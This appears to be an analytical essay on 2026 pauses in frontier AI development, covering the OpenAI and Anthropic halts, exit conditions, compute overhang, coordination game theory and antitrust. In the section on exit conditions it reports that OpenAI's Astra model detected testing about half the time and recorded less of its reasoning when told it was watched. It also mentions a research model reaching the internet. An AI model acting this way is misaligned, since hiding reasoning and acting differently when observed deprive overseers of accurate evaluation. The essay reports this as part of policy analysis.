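| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, autumn | Anthropic, winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; some other work for longer | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | The start of pretraining for the next model |
| What continued | Smaller-scale training and evaluations; preparing Astra for release | Presumably work with less capable models | Smaller-scale pretraining research; product releases |
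| Stated reason | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | A research model reached the internet | Better security for model weights and better alignment |
| Length | Two weeks for the main halt | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Who ends it | OpenAI | OpenAI, after its own tests | Anthropic |
| What outsiders could confirm | Almost nothing | The Brotli flaw, which is now on public record, but not the halt itself | That the delay is in a legal filing, but not the original date |

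All three were pauses in the loose sense of a temporary halt to a stated activity, although "postponement" is a better word for Anthropic's. They were much shorter and narrower than the pauses that the 2023 letter and PauseAI called for, and none was a conditional pause.

Neither company used a compute threshold. OpenAI's pause covered only reinforcement learning, so the company could have pretrained a model of any size during the two weeks in August.

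The August pause came closest to a capability threshold, since OpenAI acted partly because Astra might have reached the Critical level. But when further tests confirmed that it had, OpenAI added safeguards and released the model. The September pause came closest to a limit on how companies develop AI, because it restricted what the strongest models could do inside the company.

Anthropic's delay would please Anna while it lasts, assuming the postponed run is very large. It does almost nothing about Ben's worry, which Anthropic addressed separately with its 14-day wait.

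Amodei presents the delay as pacing, but one six-week delay is far too short to offset the acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving at twice its earlier rate. At that rate, even if all its progress had stopped for six weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

### What it costs to stop alone

Both companies say that stopping was a heavy burden. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure for these, but estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. That extra compute is still needed after a pause ends. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial".

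Simple arithmetic supports him, at least for his American rivals. If a rival is three months behind and keeps working, losing six weeks cuts the leader's lead by nearly half, and losing 11 days cuts it by about an eighth. Against a Chinese developer nine months behind, losing six weeks cuts the lead by about 15%. These are upper limits, because both companies kept doing useful work. Anthropic's loss relative to OpenAI is smaller still, because OpenAI had its own delays in the same half-year.

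The companies also have reasons to emphasise the disadvantages of pausing. Anthropic had to warn investors about anything that might reduce its revenue, so it said in its prospectus that pauses could leave it behind competitors. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as an argument for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Such standards would let a company be careful without falling behind, because its rivals would face the same restrictions.

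A longer pause would be harder to justify to a company that thinks it is the safest one in the race. RogerDearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is about an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. This argument is weak against a pause of a few weeks, which doesn't hand the lead to anyone, and stronger against one that lasts longer than the company's lead. It also relies on the company's own opinion that it is safer than its rivals, and every company in the race could make the same argument about itself.

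The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can tolerate stopping some of its work for a few weeks, but they provide almost no evidence about stopping for months. The nearest case is Mythos, but that model was already finished and its developer could go on training others. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) after the first pause that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Both companies' later pauses were still ad hoc, since each company chose for itself what to stop and for how long.

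## What would end a pause?

Whether a halt in training frontier models is a postponement, a pause or a ban depends on its exit condition, meaning the date, event or finding that ends it. Suppose three companies stop training on the same day. One that plans to restart in six weeks has postponed its work, one that plans to restart when outside inspectors approve its safeguards has paused, and one that plans never to restart has accepted a ban. Their data centres would look the same the next day. Someone who calls for a pause without giving an exit condition could be asking for any of the three.

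The exit condition also affects what people do during the pause. A company that expects to train again in six weeks will keep its training staff and go on buying chips. If it expects to wait ten years, it will probably move the staff to other work and will have less reason to buy chips for training.

### Four ways to end a pause

The simplest exit condition is a date. Nobody has to judge any evidence and companies can plan ahead, but training resumes on schedule even if nobody has learned much about safety. Two proposals give a length of time without fixing an end date. The 2023 open letter asked for "at least" six months, which sets a minimum but no maximum. Holliday told Nautilus that the hardwired pause might last about ten years, but its length would depend on gains in training efficiency, so somebody would have to measure those and decide when it ended.

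A technical finding can also end a pause. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their possible conditions are a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to do the development. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Those two governments would therefore judge the technical evidence, including how many experts must agree for there to be a consensus.

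One option from the AI Futures Project would bar a company from running more than, say, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group recommends a full pause only as a stopgap until rules like this are ready, but the same test could determine when a paused company may resume. This threshold is more precise than "consensus", but the precision may be misleading because nobody can check a 1% estimate against a record of past catastrophes. The group also expects companies to press the assessors for low figures.

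The third kind of ending is a political decision. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, so the pause's end would depend on the government's readiness rather than on evidence that any model was safe. A Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by underfunding the department, without voting to extend it. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, Belrose feared that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue almost unrelated to the state of safety research. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence combines a technical and a political ending by requiring both scientific consensus and public buy-in.

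Finally, a developer can decide for itself, as OpenAI did twice in 2026 and as Anthropic plans to do in January. The company chooses the evidence and how much weight to give it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

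A developer's judgement may also depend on things other than whether a model is safe. As 80,000 Hours notes, OpenAI's rules have since 2025 allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. When Anthropic loosened its promise to halt dangerous work, it cited a shift in the policy environment towards competitiveness and growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026).

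### A pause towards what?

In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs exit conditions, but it supplied none. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn, who studies information systems at the National University of Singapore, asks what such a pause would be for. He wants to know what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, how well people would have to understand how models work internally, and which institutions would have to exist. He argues that without answers, a pause is merely a deferral.

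This is a fair criticism, but Hahn treats Anthropic's text as a call for a worldwide pause, when Anthropic asked only for the option of one. Governments can develop ways to inspect data centres before they agree on when inspections should end. The missing end condition matters more for Anthropic's statement that it expects to pause if its rivals do, because a rival can't sensibly accept that offer without knowing when it could start training again.

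One reply is that nobody can yet say what evidence would be enough to end a pause. The economist Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. He uses a scenario to show why this matters. At full speed, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and delays the developer by at most 12 months so that a rival can't overtake it, so the developer has up to 30 months in total.

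Without better safety methods, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the developer spends all its computing power on safety research and each halving takes about three months, the work takes at least 17 months. If the research is half as productive, it takes about 34 months, which is more than the 30 available. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and it has to make them before it knows whether that is the case. Gan took his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the figures are meant to illustrate the problem, not to forecast what will happen.

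The same uncertainty applies to any exit condition. Setting an end date fixes how long a pause lasts but not how dangerous AI will be when training resumes, while requiring a safety test limits the danger but leaves the length open. In Gan's scenario, holding to the cap delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

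Scher and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare for a long halt and decide later when to end it. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and leaders could shorten a long halt if alignment proved easy. A tactical argument for deciding later is that people who agree that training should stop now may disagree about what safe AI would look like, and making them settle that first would delay the halt.

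But a halt with no agreed end may become permanent. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. He expected an indefinite AI pause either to collapse or to require increasingly harsh international pressure. A permanent halt would also do great harm if advanced AI could save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though he counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations could reasonably wait much longer.

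Supporters of an indefinite pause are right that nobody can write the final safety test today, but governments could already agree on who will apply it and what happens if they can't reach a decision. Suppose one treaty lapses after two years unless its members renew it, and another continues until they lift it. Even if both required the same evidence of safety, a deadlock among members would end the first pause and turn the second into an indefinite ban.

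### The compute overhang

A pause may also make progress more sudden when it ends. This is the compute overhang argument from the 2023 debate, and it has four steps:

1. Developers stop large training runs, but they keep buying chips and researchers keep finding better training methods.
2. No new frontier model uses these chips and methods, so the gap widens between the best model anyone has trained and the best model anyone could train.
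3. When the pause ends, every developer can use everything it has accumulated, and fears that its rivals will do so first.
4. The next model is a much bigger step than usual, and nobody has been able to look for problems in the models that would have come in between.

Suppose a company normally trains a new frontier model every six months. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles in that time, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training methods become three times as efficient each year, or about 1.7 times in six months. Each new model then has the equivalent of about 3.5 times as much compute as the last. After a one-year pause, the company has four times the computing power and methods three times as efficient, so its next model can have the equivalent of 12 times as much compute as the last, an increase that would normally be spread over two models.

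The company ends up roughly where it would have been without the pause, apart from the time it takes to train the new model. It has had an extra year to study its existing models but has lost the chance to study the one in between.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops:

| What stops for a year | Computing power for training | Efficiency of methods | Possible step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
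| Large training runs | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times |
| Large runs and research on training methods | 4 times | Unchanged | 4 times |
| Large runs and production of chips that can train models | Unchanged | 3 times | 3 times |
| All three | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |

These figures assume perfect compliance. The 3 in the first and third rows is probably too high, because researchers would have fewer large runs for testing their ideas.

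A pause defined only by a compute or capability threshold belongs in the first row. So does the AI Futures Project's stopgap, in which companies must use all their chips to serve customers. The group warns that companies could also generate and store training data before the pause, which would add to the jump.

The draft by Scher and colleagues belongs in the second row, since it restricts research but lets monitored factories keep producing chips. An overhang also matters when a pause collapses early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly broke the agreement could use the existing chips to move quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the members had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them.

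Limits on chip production reduce the problem most directly. The hardwired pause would do better than the third row suggests, because its designers propose, in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, phasing out the old training chips so that nobody can use them to restart the race. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could, in the worst case, halt production of new AI chips, since only a handful of factories and suppliers would have to stop. The data centre moratorium proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would protect less, because it would keep new chips out of American data centres but manufacturers could stockpile them until it ended.

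Very short pauses create little overhang. At Gan's rate, a company's computing power grows by about 17% in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, and by about 5% during its 14-day wait.

A longer pause need not end in a jump either, if the exit condition also limits the pace of the restart. In Gan's scenario, the developer normally uses half its computing power to make models more capable. After waiting a year, it has four times as much computing power, so it could follow its original schedule, a year late, by using an eighth of it for that work. It could use the rest for safety research or to serve customers. But somebody would have to enforce that limit after the pause had officially ended, when every company would be keen to catch up.

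Gan also questions whether catching up quickly is dangerous. He separates the danger of having a powerful model in the world, which grows with time, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. If the danger of moving depends only on how far a developer moves, not how fast, then catching up quickly shortens the developer's exposure to the other danger. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything from it. The same pause raises the probability if it begins after about month 13 of 18, because the developer then spends the year with a much more dangerous model.

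Gan notes that the result could reverse if faster progress makes each step disproportionately more dangerous. That condition seems likely to hold, because developers often discover a model's faults only after using it for some time. The overhang is therefore a good argument against a long pause that lets chips accumulate and then ends all at once.

### The pause on risky virus research, 2014 to 2017

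The US government has already run a research pause that was ended by a political decision. On 17 October 2014 it stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which the US health department's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) describes as research that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Officials were reconsidering the risks and benefits because of a series of safety incidents at government laboratories, according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* from NIH, the department's research agency.

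The pause covered projects that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit. HHS specified that this meant any influenza virus, including mild ones. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, described the pause as covering projects *intended* to have that effect. Under that wording, a scientist who grew influenza in ferrets to study drug resistance could have continued, even if the virus was likely to become easier to transmit. Anthropic's 14-day rule has the same weakness.

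The official wording was clearer but also covered some plainly useful work. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so some researchers were adapting the virus to mice in order to test vaccines and drugs. Officials could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, so they could resume before the pause ended.

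The pause was to last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, based on a risk-benefit assessment and the recommendations of an advisory board. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began.

By then the government had agreed on a procedure for judging each project, though nobody had shown that the research was safe. Under the new framework, an HHS panel reviewed proposals to create or use enhanced versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic before HHS decided whether to fund them. A general description of dangerous pathogens replaced the list of three virus types, so the rules could cover a virus nobody had thought of in 2014.

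The precedent shows that a government can pause a narrow kind of research, exempt some of it and replace the pause with case-by-case review. It also shows that a pause can easily run late when its end depends on a political decision. A similar delay would matter much more for AI. Virologists returned to laboratories of roughly the same size, but at Gan's rate, a developer's computing power would grow fourfold during a one-year pause and 64-fold if that pause lasted three years.

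The comparison also fails because the government relied on withholding money to stop the work. Officials could halt 21 projects that way, but they could only ask privately funded laboratories to stop. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so the US government would need a law or an agreement with the companies. Deciding what to exempt would also be harder, because one AI training run can improve both a model's medical knowledge and its hacking ability.

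## Who has to stop, and do vague terms help them agree?

Six months after the 2023 open letter, Max Tegmark told The Guardian that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but that "no company can pause alone". Campaigners have tried to get around this problem by proposing a conditional pause. In Sloan's account of the July demand, each chief executive would promise to pause if "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". A company could make that promise without fear of stopping alone, but the companies would have to agree on when the condition is met, and they could honestly disagree about what "major" and "credibly" mean.

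### Which labs are "major"?

Different people name different companies. One version of the demand, in the discussion of *You should come to the AI protest*, asks for promises from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The subscribers who sued over an alleged slowdown agreement in September named those three companies and SpaceXAI. The executives who signed a White House accord that month also included the heads of Meta and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. None of these lists includes a Chinese company or Microsoft, whose base model scored close to one of OpenAI's on OpenAI's own test data.

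A promise from a named person can also lapse when that person leaves the job. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, mentions in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* that Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive by September.

A rule could replace the list, such as counting a lab as major if its best model is at most six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek would then be major on the tests it selected for V4 Pro, but not on the US government's. A lab's status could also change during a pause. If the frontier stands still, a lab that starts eight months behind and keeps training could catch up in about eight months. The condition would then fail, and every paused lab could start again.

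It would be hard to leave open-weight developers out of a pause. If one of them published a strong model during the pause, anyone could download it and post-train it, so the pause would have to cover releases as well as training. But these developers may suspect that their rivals want a pause to shut them down. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a July letter in favour of open-weight models. Amodei responded by calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, although Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI has said it wants to develop pacing tools with the open-source community, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Working with open-weight developers is a better start if they will have to stop too.

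Trazzi added "(and China)" to the July condition. A Chinese negotiator would surely notice that, as a result, a secret Chinese military project could prevent the pause but a secret American one could not.

Even people who want the same tools disagree about who has to join. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote beside his signature on Pacing the Frontier, "We can't do this unless everyone does." PauseAI does not expect any single company or country to pause, so its *Theory of Change* concludes that the pause must be international.

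Adding labs to a pause makes it more worthwhile but less likely to start. Suppose each lab is 85% likely to stop, whatever the others do. With five labs, the chance that all four of a lab's rivals stop is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. With ten labs, it is 0.85⁹, or about 23%. In practice, the labs would watch one another, so their decisions would be linked and the chance of a full halt would probably be higher. Even so, it makes sense to name the labs and keep the list short at first.

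### What would count as "credibly"?

Anthropic's version of the condition, which Sloan quotes, requires verification that others have stopped and that nobody can use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". The second requirement is much more demanding, because inspectors can check a known rival by watching its known data centres, but to rule out a secret leap they would also have to look for undeclared ones.

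Someone also has to judge the evidence. If each lab judges for itself, a lab that wants to continue can always find the evidence unconvincing, and nobody can prove that it broke its promise. An outside judge would solve this, provided the labs chose one before a dispute arose.

The wording can even deadlock honest companies. If OpenAI will stop once Anthropic has stopped, and Anthropic will stop once OpenAI has, both can keep their promises forever without stopping. They need a rule about who goes first, or a date on which everyone stops together. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, the developer whose model fails a test stops first.

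### The promise as a game

A simple game shows why confidence matters. Two labs each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for a lab's business and safety combined.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

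Let *p* be the probability Lab A gives to Lab B pausing. Lab A can expect 3*p* if it pauses and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 if it races. Pausing is better when 3*p* > *p* + 1, which is true when *p* is more than 50%.

Game theorists call the game above a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their places. Both labs like a joint pause best, because a lab that races alone still has to live with AI it may not be able to control. Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game a lab does best by racing alone. If a lone racer got 4 instead of 2, Lab A would do better by racing whatever Lab B did, and no amount of confidence in Lab B would change that.

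Which game the labs are playing depends on what their leaders believe. A leader who thinks that getting to superintelligence first is worth almost any risk is in a prisoner's dilemma, and will stop only if cheating is punished or rivals would quickly notice it and resume development. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expects that in an international race "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", is describing something closer to a stag hunt. For people who share his view, the main task is to raise *p*.

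Vague definitions lower the chance that Lab B will stop what Lab A wants it to stop, even if both labs do exactly what they think they have promised. Suppose Lab A wants post-training to stop as well as pretraining. It thinks it 80% likely that Lab B reads "frontier model development" the same way, 80% likely that they agree on which labs are major, and 75% likely that they accept the same evidence as credible. If these are independent, the chance that Lab B will stop what Lab A wants is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%, so Lab A should race even though Lab B is honest.

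If the labs wrote down a shared definition of frontier model development, the first 80% would become 100% and the total would rise to 60%, making pausing the better choice. These numbers are invented too, but they show how one definition could change the decision.

One lab's doubts can also add to another's. If Lab A suspects that Lab B has done the same calculation and got 48%, it should expect Lab B to race, which lowers Lab A's own confidence much further.

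The calculation is too pessimistic in treating a misunderstanding as if Lab B had not stopped at all. Suppose Lab B halts pretraining but continues post-training, and this is worth 1.5 to Lab A whether or not Lab A pauses. The misunderstanding then gives Lab A no reason to race, and it should pause as long as a full halt by Lab B is more likely than no halt. So loose terms do the most damage when a lab can comply, as it understands the terms, while continuing the work its rivals fear most, for example by canceling a training run and using the chips for automated AI research.

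### The case for loose wording

The same game also provides the best argument for loose wording. A lab's confidence depends on whether it thinks the others want to pause at all, and a vague statement that many people sign is evidence that they do. Jeff Klingner of Google argues in his comment on Pacing the Frontier that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs can see that the others also want to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing.

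Fewer people would have signed a more precise text. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the organisers were right to write "pace" instead of "pause" and to leave out the full extent of the danger. He describes the phrase about the need to "address emerging risks" as "maximally ambiguous on purpose". People could sign the text whether they were worried about this year's hacking incidents or about human extinction.

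The comments show how much disagreement the wording accommodated:

- Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet.
- Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, writes that to slow down "does not mean decrease pace of research and development" but to put more effort into safety.
- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge and not to slow while competitors advance.
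- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines fears that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power.
- Lauren Deason of Meta says "much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means.

Only 70 of the 1,134 people who had signed by 28 July left a comment, so the others may disagree more or less than those 70 do. We can also infer little from the list about employees who didn't sign. According to a count that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, although the most senior people signed at much higher rates. Hardly anyone from SpaceXAI seems to have signed, and a pause that depended on every major lab would need SpaceXAI to take part.

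Protest organisers have also gained from a simple demand. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at the July march, and quoted the writer Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. Those people might well have stayed at home if the demand had been a limit on post-training. In an appeal to hesitant employees, *You should come to the AI protest* accepts that someone still has to do the hard work of "operationalizing" a pause, and argues that public pressure makes it more likely.

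Polls suggest that the general idea is popular. Longterm Wiki puts American support for pausing AI development at about 70%. In the Future of Life Institute's polling, 64% supported its narrower demand, a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public agree, and 5% preferred the status quo. The difference in support is small, and may come from the choice of respondents as much as from the question. But the two percentages don't measure support for the same policy, since someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better chatbots. They also don't show how many people would support a pause that China refused to join, or one that delayed a new medicine. Longterm Wiki lists no policy victories for PauseAI, despite the public support it reports for a pause.

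### Endorsements that bind nobody

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the employees' statement but thought it far too soft. His main complaint, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, is about the same ambiguous phrase, "emerging risks". He argues that readers will take it to mean models that break out of tests and hack other companies, while many signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Soares would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also prefers that wording, but thinks far fewer people would have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

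Soares has identified a practical danger. An official who believes the problem is leaky sandboxes will pay for better ones, and could then truthfully say that the government had responded to the employees.

Loose wording also lets a company support a pause without changing what it does. Axios reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, so a company that the tools might one day restrain helped describe them. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He may well be right, but a company could agree with him and keep going at 95% of maximum speed, or at full speed for another year.

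Lobbying is a better guide to what a company will accept, because a bill has to specify its terms. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, praised Amodei's November essay on legislation but noted that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft from October that would override some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock understands that Anthropic's position is that the bill was a mistake, but he doesn't believe this. As a fair test, he suggests that Congress write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

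Vague wording makes sense for a petition that asks governments to start work, because nobody has to act on a shared definition yet. But a rival who relies on a promise to stop needs to know at least which labs it covers, what they will stop doing, and who decides whether they have stopped.

### Trump's refusal and China's suspicion

Neither of the two governments whose cooperation matters most has accepted the idea. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that after Amodei's September essay, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He also dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Trump was saying that he prefers a lead to a joint pause, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

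The Trump administration reviews new models before release, but the reviews are voluntary and private. Ramos writes in The Tribune that an executive order asks frontier companies for up to 30 days' access before they give a model to other trusted partners. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the confidential voluntary framework behind his 2 June order. Other countries can't treat the framework as a reason to slow down if they can't read it.

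Chinese officials called the American proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". They had some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and wanted to widen the American lead. China Daily compared the plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

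If everyone stops today, the country that is behind stays behind, so a joint pause may be worth less to China than to the United States. Suppose China values it at 2.5 instead of 3, with the other numbers unchanged. Pausing is then the better choice for China only if it is more than 67% confident that the United States will stop. If China values a joint pause at 2 or less, pausing is never the better choice, however much it trusts the United States. Clearer definitions wouldn't help in that case. The United States would have to offer something, such as access to chips for uses other than frontier training, but Amodei's plan to restrict chip exports does the opposite.

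### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of controls that it asks of companies with frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't break into other systems.
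2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These commitments are useful, and the first would have applied to the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, so in that respect it has better coverage than the employees' petition.

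But none of these four layers would make a company stop. They include no level of risk at which training must end, no limit on AI-assisted research, and no penalty. An auditor could report that a company's controls had failed, and the company could keep training while its board considered the report. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He also mentioned a committee to oversee the industry, but The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that it was unclear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would have any force.

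The accord also leaves out some AI developers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed it.

Self-policing may not survive a commercial race. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* observes that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals sometimes can. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and contrasts this with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists did much to keep DNA research from getting ahead of safety.

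### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which includes both the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good.

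Burnham didn't propose a pause. His core principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, is vague enough for nearly every government to sign, and each could decide for itself what control requires. A company that lets AI run most of its research could say people are in control because they can switch the AI off. Someone who shares Ben's worry would say people lost control when they stopped understanding the research.

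Britain's AI Security Institute may supply some of the missing detail, since it is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which has about $10 million a year according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The timetable is slow. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027, more than a year after Amodei warned of an internet-wide attack by AI agents within 6 to 12 months. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. American support is also doubtful. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail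 AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### May rivals agree to slow down?

American companies that make a conditional promise to each other also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to compete less. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to slow down, which makes subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The subscribers also cite the employees' July statement.

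The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the suit as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company that decides alone to slow its work for safety, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, or to companies that ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

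On that view, the pauses of 2026 were legal because each company stopped independently, and a pause that Congress ordered would be legal too. An offer such as "We will stop if you stop" is legally doubtful because it invites a rival to agree.

The public endorsements in September were so vague that it's hard to say what the companies agreed to do, which should help them in court. A working pause needs precise terms, including a list of labs and a starting date, but writing those terms down would create much better evidence of an agreement.

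Amodei foresaw the legal difficulty and asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies can start work on safety without waiting for an exemption. Both can be right, since each company can adopt outside evaluators on its own, but companies would take a real legal risk if they agreed to halt training together.

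In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) want the labs to negotiate a pacing framework jointly. The five sponsors, from New York, Illinois and California, do not see this as a replacement for legislation, but they think AI is moving faster than governments can. Their letter does not protect companies from federal antitrust law, so the labs would still need a federal waiver or statute.

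### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

Many critics suspect that a slowdown would favor the companies already in front, as agreements to hold back tend to do, which is partly why antitrust law exists. Ramos worries in The Tribune that Amodei's proposals could head off stricter government regulation, and that an industry-run safety body would let companies decide how much risk everyone else should accept. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reports that critics called Anthropic's June proposal cover for its stock market listing. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also examines whether the proposal had commercial motives.

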